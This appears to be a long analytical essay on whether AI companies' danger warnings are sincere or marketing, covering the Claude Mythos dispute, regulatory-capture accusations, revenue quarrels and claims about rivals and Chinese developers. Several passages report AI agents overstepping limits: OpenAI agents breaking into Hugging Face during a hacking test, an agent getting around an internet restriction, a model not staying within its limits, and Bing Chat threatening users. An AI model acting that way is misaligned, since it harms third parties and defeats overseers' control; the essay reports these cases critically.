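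The EU AI Act allows far larger fines. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. For a developer with revenue of $35 billion, the maximum would be about $1.05 billion, roughly a thousand times California's limit. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently, so it may be fined for careless testing as well as for lying.

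The Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand the access this requires. This is the most direct legal remedy for weak testing, because the evaluators can try harder than the company did. But the Commission does not have to evaluate every model, and the value of an evaluation will depend on whether the Commission has staff who know how to get the best performance out of a new system. European whistleblower rules also protect people who report violations of the Act.

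Companies that sell shares face a further constraint, since investor-protection law can punish them for hiding risks as well as for inflating prospects.

### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Critics of AI companies often compare them with older industries that played down the harm they caused. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe a "deny and delay" strategy that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies promoted biased research, publicised the remaining doubts, and told governments to wait for more evidence.

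Some oil companies also understated risks in the strict sense, because they had good evidence of their own. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes found in 2023 that between 63% and 83% of the global warming projections by Exxon's scientists from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. In public, the company emphasised how uncertain such projections were.

Casper and colleagues warn that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy could cause similar delays, because the companies control much of the evidence. For example, after Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Casper and colleagues also criticise a prominent article in favour of evidence-based policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 contributors had industry ties. Those ties do not refute the article's argument, and Casper and colleagues themselves caution against treating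 everyone who makes it as part of the same group.

The comparison with tobacco companies fails in some important ways. A tobacco company could deny that cigarettes caused cancer without making them less attractive to smokers. An AI company often sells the same ability that makes its model dangerous. For example, a model that finds weaknesses in software for defenders can also find them for attackers. Playing down the danger therefore means playing down the product. Some AI executives have also warned publicly that their product might kill everyone, which tobacco executives did not do.

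In another respect, AI companies can understate risks more easily than tobacco companies could. Doctors could compare smokers with non-smokers without a cigarette maker's permission, and climate scientists could measure temperatures without Exxon's. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees or a law requires it to give them access. The worst harms people fear from AI also have not happened, so there are no death statistics to check a company's reassurances against.

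## Warnings that a company's own model is dangerous

The ability that makes a model dangerous is often one that customers pay for, so a warning about a model can work as an advertisement for it. The warning also justifies selling the model only to selected customers at a high price. If politicians respond with strict rules, a rich company can afford to comply more easily than smaller rivals.

A danger claim is also harder to check than a claim that a model is the best on the market, because customers cannot try a model that its developer considers too dangerous to release. If critics are right about these advantages, a company would issue warnings whether or not it was worried, and listeners should learn little from them.

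### Hype, capture and evasion

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, which he discussed on the podcast behind Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. LeCun (2023) praised the essay in a post and defined criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's imagined dangers and mirrors its advocates' hype. A critic who warns that a product will control people's minds has, on this account, accepted the seller's claim that the product works. This can happen even when everyone involved is sincere. Vinsel was complaining mainly about critics, but others have since applied the idea to executives who both sell the technology and warn about it.

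David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of deliberate manipulation. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his October 2025 post, in which he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups. Sacks called this regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to a company's own advantage. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) gives his fuller argument that Anthropic uses fear to win rules that only it can easily follow.

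Fortune also reports that a critic named Baker had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". This second-hand story may be wrong. If it is right, it supports the charge of ambition but weakens the charge of fear-mongering, because Amodei would have been making the same enormous claims about AI in private as in public.

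In late 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, Yann LeCun replied that companies were using dubious studies to shut out open-source competitors. LeCun also had a stake in the argument, because he still worked for Meta, which had released open-weight models (ones anyone can download).

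The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing for rules that affect open-weight models than for rules that affect start-ups in general. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts most start-ups from its heaviest requirements. But if a law required every developer to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, Anthropic could comply by switching off access, while a developer that had published its model for download could not comply. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that closed developers stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. It also reports Amodei's argument that nobody can update the safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it. That argument is correct, and Anthropic would profit from a law based on it.

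Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, thinks warnings help companies avoid responsibility. In a passage reproduced in *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel*, he complains that AI companies pose as "stoic observers" of a terrible future they are building themselves. He calls this "doom-trolling" and advises customers to ask what they are getting for their money.

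### GPT-2

The precedent people usually cite is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI said people might use it to produce fake news or spam, and at first published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two young researchers, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already published their own replication of it.

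Critics accused OpenAI of using fear to publicize GPT-2 in 2019, and the announcement attracted far more attention than papers on text generators usually did. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but it needed money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. OpenAI also described the staged release as an experiment in how to publish such models. Starting with a model that turned out to be fairly harmless might be a sensible way to practice for more dangerous ones. Amodei and Jack Clark, who later helped found Anthropic, worked at OpenAI then.

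### The dispute over Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said it did not plan to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026), published by Anthropic, claimed that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

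Anthropic described three of these in detail. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third case, Mythos combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a machine. Programmers had already fixed all three, so outsiders could study them safely.

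For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a written description of the flaw. Once the flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release the description, and anyone can check that it produces the same code. A match proves that Anthropic had written the description by April, but other people can't judge whether the flaw was serious until they read it.

Anthropic gave model access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

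Sam Altman, a competitor, called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing", but within five months his company had restricted GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities too. BEP Research, a newsletter, cited the prices as evidence that Anthropic was short of hardware and had presented the shortage as caution. A shortage could explain why Anthropic limited access, but not why it gave free access to organisations that look after widely used software, since a company that was only short of chips would have sold access to the highest bidders.

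NewsX's *Mythos drama* reports that LeCun dismissed the affair as "BS from self-delusion". This differs from his earlier accusation, because people who have deluded themselves are not running a cynical marketing campaign, though the public may end up equally misinformed.

#### What independent tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute soon published its own tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended network.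 Mythos failed to complete a second simulated attack, on industrial equipment.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version, tested later, finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck alone would produce the improvement from 3 to 6 on the first simulation nearly one time in five, but the success on the second makes luck a less likely explanation.

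OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the original version of Mythos. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in late April, and no catastrophe followed. Sceptics reasonably asked why Mythos had needed such unusual treatment.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons why some comparisons found little difference between Mythos and GPT-5.5. Some used an early version of Mythos that was about as good as GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic's partners had received a much stronger one. Many of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models. Epoch combined about fifteen tests into an index and found that the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months, while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. A few of the scores came from the developers themselves, including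 one from a test Anthropic had designed, but some of the largest gains were on outsiders' tests.

Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw. The evidence that Mythos was unusually good at finding new flaws is weaker. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws reported rose to 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Anthropic was paying for a huge search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a start-up, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it unaided.

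The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of networking software, had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. Epoch concluded that Mythos was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them may have been mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better identified which flaws mattered.

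Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on Epoch's general index, which covers many kinds of ability. His objection is compatible with Epoch's finding, since a model can be far ahead in one field and close to trend overall. It is a good reply to people who treated Mythos as a sudden leap towards superintelligence, but Anthropic's announcement was mainly about cybersecurity and programming.

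Marcus also points out that a widely shared graph of the model's progress counted tasks it completed only half the time. A tool that fails that often is unsuitable for many jobs. His objection is weaker for cybersecurity, where Mythos completed all six of the AI Security Institute's longest tasks every time, each of which would take experts at least eight hours. But six tasks is a small sample, and the institute had timed humans on them only a handful of times.

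Anthropic's claim was therefore largely accurate about exploiting flaws but somewhat inflated about finding them. It was also very good advertising, and its accuracy does not show whether Anthropic cared more about warning people or about advertising.

### The warnings of June 2026

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic confidentially filed for a public share sale. The same week it published *When AI builds itself*, which called for countries to coordinate a "slowdown or pause". The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that on 8 June OpenAI made its own confidential filing, and Altman and the company's chief scientist proposed an international body with the power to slow AI development. It also reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model of the same class as Mythos, with safeguards, and that Amodei called for binding regulation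 a day later.

Marcus told Daily Sabah that the talk of slowing down "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to calm a public backlash against AI. On this reading, the companies wanted to seem responsible, rather than to make their models sound powerful, so that angry voters and politicians would not scare investors away.

Their proposals committed them to very little. Anthropic would support a pause only if no competitor used it to get ahead, a condition nobody expected to be met soon. In February it had also revised its safety policy to list some precautions that it thought the whole industry should take but would not promise to take alone. The Next Web notes that calling for international coordination requires no sacrifice, and suggests that such papers may serve as "reputational insurance" in case something goes wrong.

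A warning's closeness to a model launch is weak evidence of a motive, because both companies were releasing models every four to six weeks and a warning on any day would have fallen within three weeks of a launch. Share-sale filings are much rarer, so a warning in the same week as one is less likely to be a coincidence. A monthly count of each company's warnings would show whether they became more frequent before the filings. Without that count, the June warnings fit both Marcus's explanation and a simpler one, that the companies were continuing to give the kind of warnings they had given for years.

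### Old beliefs and new enemies

Altman was warning about AI before OpenAI existed. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a 2015 blog post in which he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, Amodei was at Google and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on how AI systems could cause accidents. It did not predict human extinction. A better-known statement from 2023 compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It is weaker evidence of sincerity because Altman, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were all running companies that built advanced AI when they signed it.

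These men warned about AI early, so it is unlikely that they invented their fears to sell a product. People who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely than others to worry about it and also more likely to start a company to build it. Their warnings can therefore be both sincere and commercially useful without anyone having planned it. The fears could still be wrong, since people can hold a mistaken belief for decades.

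Anthropic's warnings have also made it enemies. After Sacks's attack in October 2025, Clark called the accusation "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei also stressed how close his views were to those of Vice President JD Vance. Anthropic's leaders evidently thought the hostility could hurt them, but they continued to issue warnings. A company interested only in publicity might have stopped once the publicity turned hostile.

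In June 2026 the US government blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models. TechCentral.ie reports that LeCun, usually a critic of the company, compared the ban to outlawing the printing press. Anthropic's warnings that these models were dangerous may have cost it foreign sales, if they were the reason officials acted. But the government could have reached the same view from its own tests.

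### What the restrictions and pauses cost

Some companies did more than talk, and Spence's test for costly signals applies to what they did.

Anthropic restricted Mythos for about nine weeks, until it released Fable 5 to the public, and gave up whatever it would have earned from general sales in that time. *Against credulous AI hype* suggests that Mythos was not ready for release anyway and that Anthropic was building excitement before its share sale. If so, the restriction cost almost nothing. The free use cost Anthropic only computing power, and even at its full price of $100 million it came to about 0.15% of the $65 billion that Anthropic raised in May. The donations of $4 million to open-source groups were smaller still. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted better safeguards before a wide release, and Fable 5 did have new ones. A company worried about its model would act this way,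 but one with an unfinished product could have followed the same timetable.

OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a test of their hacking skills. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in training got around an internet restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and other uses of its most capable models that involved tools, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

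The August pause lasted two weeks, about a ninth of the four-month lead that the best closed models have had over open-weight ones, so it hurt OpenAI's competitive position modestly. It may have cost little money, because OpenAI could use the idle chips to serve customers. How much the September pause hurt OpenAI depends on how long it lasted and what OpenAI did with its chips meanwhile.

Fear of lawsuits could also have produced these pauses. OpenAI would have looked reckless if it had carried on as before after its agents broke into another company's computers, and a US senator opened an inquiry in September. The pauses are therefore decent evidence that OpenAI took its failures of control seriously, but weak evidence of what its executives believe about superintelligence. They are also poor advertising, since few businesses want to buy agents that break into other companies' computers.

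GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits it had been given. The public learned of the decision to shelve it from a newspaper (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). By late November, OpenAI was selling a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.1 would have raised revenue by 5% for six weeks (both numbers are invented), the delay cost about $300 million at OpenAI's September run rate of almost $50 billion, a substantial sum but small compared with the company's quarterly losses. A company with no worries about catastrophe might also have accepted that loss, because an agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product.

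In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic would give up nothing by proposing coordination unless others agreed to it, and a slowdown that bound everyone would leave today's leaders in front. The essay was still a risk two months before a share sale, since investors might have refused to pay for growth that the chief executive wanted to slow. But they ordered far more shares than were on offer.

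Anthropic committed to outside evaluation without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluation can lead to public criticism, as when METR criticized Anthropic's August risk report. A company that was bluffing would have more to lose from it, so this commitment is better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the rest of the essay.

### Telling a warning from an advertisement

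A frightened company and a cynical one would both restrict a release, make an alarming announcement close to a launch, and call for everybody to slow down together, so these actions are weak evidence of a company's motives. Independent tests showed that much of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos was true, but they do not settle its motive either, because an honest advertiser would also have welcomed them.

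The kind of danger a company reports helps indicate whether its warning is marketing. A warning that a model is very good at hacking makes the product look capable, and security companies may want to buy it. But when a company reports that its model ignores limits or escapes from tests, it is describing a defect that would put off most customers. OpenAI's disclosures about its agents describe such defects, so they are hard to explain as marketing, although OpenAI had little choice about making some of them once Hugging Face had reported the break-in.

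Private documents are the best evidence of whether a company believes its own warnings, because it has nothing to advertise in them. If a company exaggerates danger for publicity, its internal estimates should be less alarming than its public warnings. Outsiders have compared the two in only one case, Anthropic's August risk report, and METR found that the private version expressed more concern than the public one. But this was one report about one risk, and Anthropic knew that METR would read it. Investigators or courts could make a much better comparison if they obtained ordinary internal messages that were not written for outsiders.

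## What companies say about their rivals

A company can gain by describing a rival as weak or as dangerously strong, depending on who is listening. Making a rival look weak can help attract customers, who don't want to build their software around models that have stopped improving, as well as researchers and investors, who prefer a company that is ahead. Making a rival look strong can help with governments, because officials who believe that a foreign developer is catching up may restrict its access to chips, subsidise its American competitors or relax the rules at home. Claiming that a rival is further ahead than it admits can also help win a court case if a contract depends on how advanced the technology is.

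The rival often can't refute either story without revealing unreleased models or confidential accounts, and listeners would expect it to deny the story without evidence whether or not it was true.

### OpenAI's memo about Anthropic

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent employees a four-page memo meant to reassure them about Anthropic's growth, and it soon leaked. According to Mint, she accused Anthropic of a "strategic misstep" in not securing enough computing power, and said customers were experiencing "throttling [limits on use], weaker availability, and a less reliable experience". She wrote that OpenAI had foreseen the demand and now had a structural advantage. She also called Anthropic's message one of "fear" and "restriction", much as Altman did when he dismissed the Mythos announcement that month.

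Dresser was probably right about the shortage, since OpenAI's sales staff talk to businesses that use both companies' models, and Anthropic later bought more computing power from SpaceX. But a company can be short of chips to serve its customers while its models keep improving. Days before the memo leaked, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which did better than any earlier model in the AI Security Institute's simulated attack.

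OpenAI's figures for investors made its lead over Anthropic in computing power look larger than it may have been. Clubic's *OpenAI accuse Anthropic de gonfler ses revenus de 8 milliards de dollars* reports that an investor document projected 30 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI in 2030, against 7 to 8 gigawatts for Anthropic at the end of 2027, about three years earlier. If Anthropic had 7.5 gigawatts at the end of 2027 and increased its capacity by 59% a year, it would also reach 30 gigawatts by the end of 2030.

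The memo also promised a new OpenAI model, code-named Spud, that would make all the company's core products "significantly better", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products*. Press reports identified Spud as GPT-5.5, which came out later that month and rivalled the first version of Mythos. But OpenAI's advantage in computing power did not soon bring it a commercial lead. In August, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that the gap between the companies had widened.

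### Whose revenue was larger?

Dresser's most serious accusation was that Anthropic had inflated its $30 billion run rate by about $8 billion. The dispute concerns sales through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google.

Suppose a customer pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon, and Amazon keeps $25 (an invented share). Anthropic records $100 of revenue and a cost of $25. When OpenAI sells through Microsoft, it records only what is left after Microsoft's share, which would be $75 here. The profit is the same under both methods. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic told Reuters it is the "principal" in these sales, meaning that it supplies the service itself and the cloud companies only distribute it. Clubic says that both methods comply with American accounting standards.

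Subtracting $8 billion would leave Anthropic with a run rate of $22 billion. Gizmodo pointed out that this would put it behind OpenAI, whose reported run rate was about $24 billion. A correction of $5 billion would have left Anthropic ahead. OpenAI could not see Anthropic's contracts with its partners, so it had to estimate how much of Anthropic's business went through them and what share they kept. If 60% of Anthropic's sales went through partners, for example, the partners would have had to keep 44% of the revenue from those sales for the $8 billion figure to be right.

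Dresser was right that investors should not compare the two run rates directly, but "inflated" was too strong a word for a permitted method that Anthropic was willing to defend in public. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* observes that private companies report recurring revenue so opaquely that the figures are easy to attack. The same difference in methods may have contributed to the mistaken figure for OpenAI's run rate in September.

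OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and whichever filed first could influence how investors judged the other. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Reuters that Anthropic could set the pattern for how frontier developers report their finances if it listed first. OpenAI had made its complaint to investors as well as to employees.

Dresser conceded that Anthropic's focus on programming had given it an "early wedge" in the market. This is better evidence of Anthropic's strength than the same claim from Anthropic's sales staff would be, because Dresser would have preferred it to be false.

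### Other claims that a rival had fallen behind

In June 2025, while Meta was trying to hire his researchers, Sam Altman said on his brother's podcast that Meta's AI efforts had not worked as well as the company had hoped, and that he didn't think Meta was great at innovation. The first remark was fair, since Llama 4 had disappointed many developers and Meta released no successor for months. But when Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's new laboratory, appeared in April 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it among the top five. Someone who had turned down a job at Meta because of Altman's remarks would have relied on a poor forecast of its progress.

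Altman was more generous about Google in private. In an autumn 2025 memo obtained by The Information, he told employees that Google had been doing excellent work and that OpenAI should expect a rough period. That November, Google released Gemini 3, which led many public benchmarks. In December, Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT.

The two OpenAI memos show why an internal document can be unreliable evidence about a competitor. Altman may have wanted to make his staff work harder, and Dresser wanted to cheer hers up. Senior managers also know that a message to thousands of employees may leak. Altman's memo is more credible because he would have had little reason to praise Google if he thought its models were poor.

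Claims that a company's training runs have failed are the hardest to check. In November 2025 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its work to investors, wrote that OpenAI had not completed a successful full-scale pretraining run for a widely deployed new frontier model since GPT-4o in May 2024. Because the claim covers only widely deployed models, it could exclude GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 and withdrew from its service for software developers within months. OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.2, was better than its predecessor on many benchmarks. This is evidence against concluding that OpenAI's products had stopped improving, but the claim about pretraining could still be true, because better post-training could have produced the gains.

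### Musk's claim that GPT-4 was AGI

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. On 29 February 2024 he sued OpenAI in a California court. His *Complaint* (Musk, 2024) claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, was already artificial general intelligence (AGI). Under the clause that OpenAI and Microsoft have since removed, Microsoft's licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, so Microsoft would have lost its rights to GPT-4 if the court had agreed with Musk. Musk also asked the court to make OpenAI publish its research. When he made a similar demand in a second lawsuit, Fortune (2024) noted that the demand would also serve xAI's interests.

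The complaint cited GPT-4's exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on a test for wine waiters. It also quoted Microsoft researchers who thought GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI, although "incomplete" counts against Musk's argument. He made the claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

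OpenAI had itself publicized some of this evidence, announcing the bar exam result when it launched GPT-4. In 2024, the researcher Eric Martínez re-examined the result and found that the comparison group included many people who had already failed the exam. Compared with a more typical group, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. Musk was therefore using an overstatement by OpenAI to support his own larger overstatement about the company.

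The Decoder contrasted the complaint with GPT-4's weak results on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require reasoning and web searches. The GAIA paper reported that people answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 with plug-in tools answered 15%. With that score, GPT-4 did not match human ability across most kinds of work.

The lawsuit gave OpenAI a reason to play down its best product. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that GPT-4 could do small tasks in many jobs but that people still did vastly more of the world's work. He added that an AGI would be able to "devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges", which GPT-4 could not do, according to Axios' *Memos* (2024). His assessment was correct, and it gave outsiders a standard to apply to later models. The system behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would arguably meet that part of Kwon's definition,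 though not necessarily the rest.

Fortune (2024) reported in March that OpenAI had called Musk's claims "frivolous" and "incoherent" in court. Musk withdrew the lawsuit on 11 June without giving a reason, a day before a judge was due to hear OpenAI's request to dismiss it, according to Malay Mail's *Elon Musk withdraws lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024). In August he sued again in federal court. The Decoder's *Musk's new lawsuit against OpenAI argues Microsoft contract is invalid* (2024) reports that he kept the argument about AGI and the Microsoft licence.

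By the 2026 trial, the case was mainly about whether OpenAI had broken its promise to remain a charity. The judge told jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and barred both sides from discussing the risks of AGI in detail, according to The Information. On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted that finding and dismissed his claims without deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that he plans to appeal.

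OpenAI argued that Elon Musk's lawsuit was meant to slow its growth and help xAI, according to CityNews' *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (2026). But Musk's claim about OpenAI's model would have been a poor way to promote xAI, because it implied that his own company was far behind. He evidently expected to gain more from a ruling against OpenAI than he would lose by praising its model.

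### Chinese developers and the US government

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Its results were close to those of the best American reasoning models then on sale. Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. American companies then gave the US government quite different accounts of how strong DeepSeek was.

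In a letter to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI wrote that America's lead over China in AI "is not wide and is narrowing" and compared the risks of using DeepSeek with those of using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The letter also asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted material. Officials were more likely to grant both requests if they believed China was close behind.

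Anthropic's Dario Amodei played down DeepSeek's achievement. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that DeepSeek's V3 model came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was roughly what you would expect from the industry's usual rate of improvement. Amodei wanted tighter export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. These controls would have looked useless if DeepSeek had caught up with very few chips, so they were easier to defend if it was still behind and needed more.

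Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that DeepSeek's model contained no new scientific advance, though he also called it probably the best work he had seen from China.

Nvidia had the opposite interest from Amodei, because it wanted to sell chips in China. Jensen Huang told the Financial Times in November 2025 that China was "going to win the AI race", then said in a statement that the country was "nanoseconds" behind America. Nvidia argued that American companies should compete for Chinese customers because Chinese suppliers would otherwise take the market. OpenAI and Nvidia both described China as strong, but OpenAI used this to argue for lighter rules on AI developers, while Nvidia used it to argue for selling China more chips.

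Independent estimates put Chinese models several months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The more recent average lag of four months for open-weight models also largely reflects Chinese developers, who make most of the best ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found the best American models ahead on almost every benchmark. The center was not neutral, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI.

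Amodei's estimate of seven to ten months was therefore a good one, and OpenAI's "narrowing" also fits the figures. The companies disagreed mostly about what to emphasise. Even a four-month lead gives a company that releases a model every four to six weeks enough time to release about three.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Chinese companies of distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model without permission. OpenAI told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American research. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Such an accusation makes a competitor seem both threatening and less skilled. Anthropic argued that people had mistaken the results of this copying for proof that export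 controls were failing.

Anthropic could count the exchanges in its own records, but it could judge less well how much they had helped the Chinese companies. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, less than 1% of the total, and about 13 million to MiniMax. The DeepSeek figure is weak evidence that copying Claude explained DeepSeek's progress. Outsiders could not inspect Anthropic's records or the Chinese companies' training data.

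Amodei had better evidence about sales, since a chief executive would normally know who had won the contracts his company lost. In January 2026 he told Bloomberg at Davos that Anthropic had almost never lost a contract to a Chinese model. But many of Anthropic's customers are large American businesses, which may avoid Chinese models for security reasons, and people who download a free model never ask Anthropic for a price.

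### A smaller company accuses the leaders of lying

In September 2026, Uljan Sharka, who runs the company the European Union chose to build an open-source frontier model, Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety. *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026) reports his claims that AI has reached a plateau, that the leading companies train their "autonomous" agents to behave alarmingly, and that talk of doom supports their valuations before they sell shares. He also thinks they want a delay so that they can build something that matches their hype.

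VandeHei points out that Sharka sells a competing product, AI systems that customers own and control, and has never seen the private models that OpenAI and Anthropic say they are worried about. If customers believed Sharka, they would have less reason to pay for the leading companies' models or wait for the next ones. A slowdown would also matter less to them if they thought the technology had already stopped improving.

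Sharka's claim of a plateau was already hard to defend in September. Even on ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra had just scored far higher than Claude Opus 5 had in July. He also described AI models as "digital books" that do what people tell them to. That does not fit the break-in at Hugging Face, a real company outside the agents' test.

Sharka's claim about training is more plausible in a weaker form. Training does shape how agents behave, and researchers often discover alarming behaviour in artificial situations they design to provoke it. But an agent can learn to break rules without anyone intending it, if its training rewards finishing tasks and doesn't penalise breaking rules to finish them. To show that the companies faked the behaviour, he would need evidence of what they rewarded and why, which outsiders don't have.

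His suspicion that companies are buying time is also hard to test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company with a disappointing model might blame safety for the delay. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within weeks, so it gained little time, if any.

### What a rival can and cannot know

Rivals have some advantages over other outsiders in judging a company's progress. They build similar systems, so they can often tell whether a claimed cost or training method is plausible. They can test each other's released models thoroughly, and they learn from customers and job applicants where a competitor is winning. When a developer says it keeps losing programming customers to a rival, the claim is very credible because the developer knows the facts and the admission hurts it.

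AI companies know much less about each other's unreleased models. PJ Media's *AI Companies Are Building Models They Barely Understand and Can't Control* (2026), quoting Axios, reports a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic about keeping future frontier models for internal use. If they did, each would lose its best way of judging the other. They already lack information about each other's business plans. The Indian Express reports that executives at both companies pressed their share-sale advisers for insight into the other's plans, and that some banks set up barriers between their teams to prevent leaks.

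A company's actions toward a rival are often more informative than its statements, because a company wouldn't change its plans merely to flatter a competitor. In mid-November 2022 OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. OpenAI had considered launching its own in March 2023, but Altman told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. The rumours were correct. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude early in 2022 and held it back. People who spoke to Reuters said Amodei moved researchers to reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

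A company that reacts this way takes its rival seriously, but it may not be sure that the rival is ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rushing out a product costs $10 million and being second to market would cost $100 million. The company should rush if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the rumour is true and that rushing would get its product to market first.

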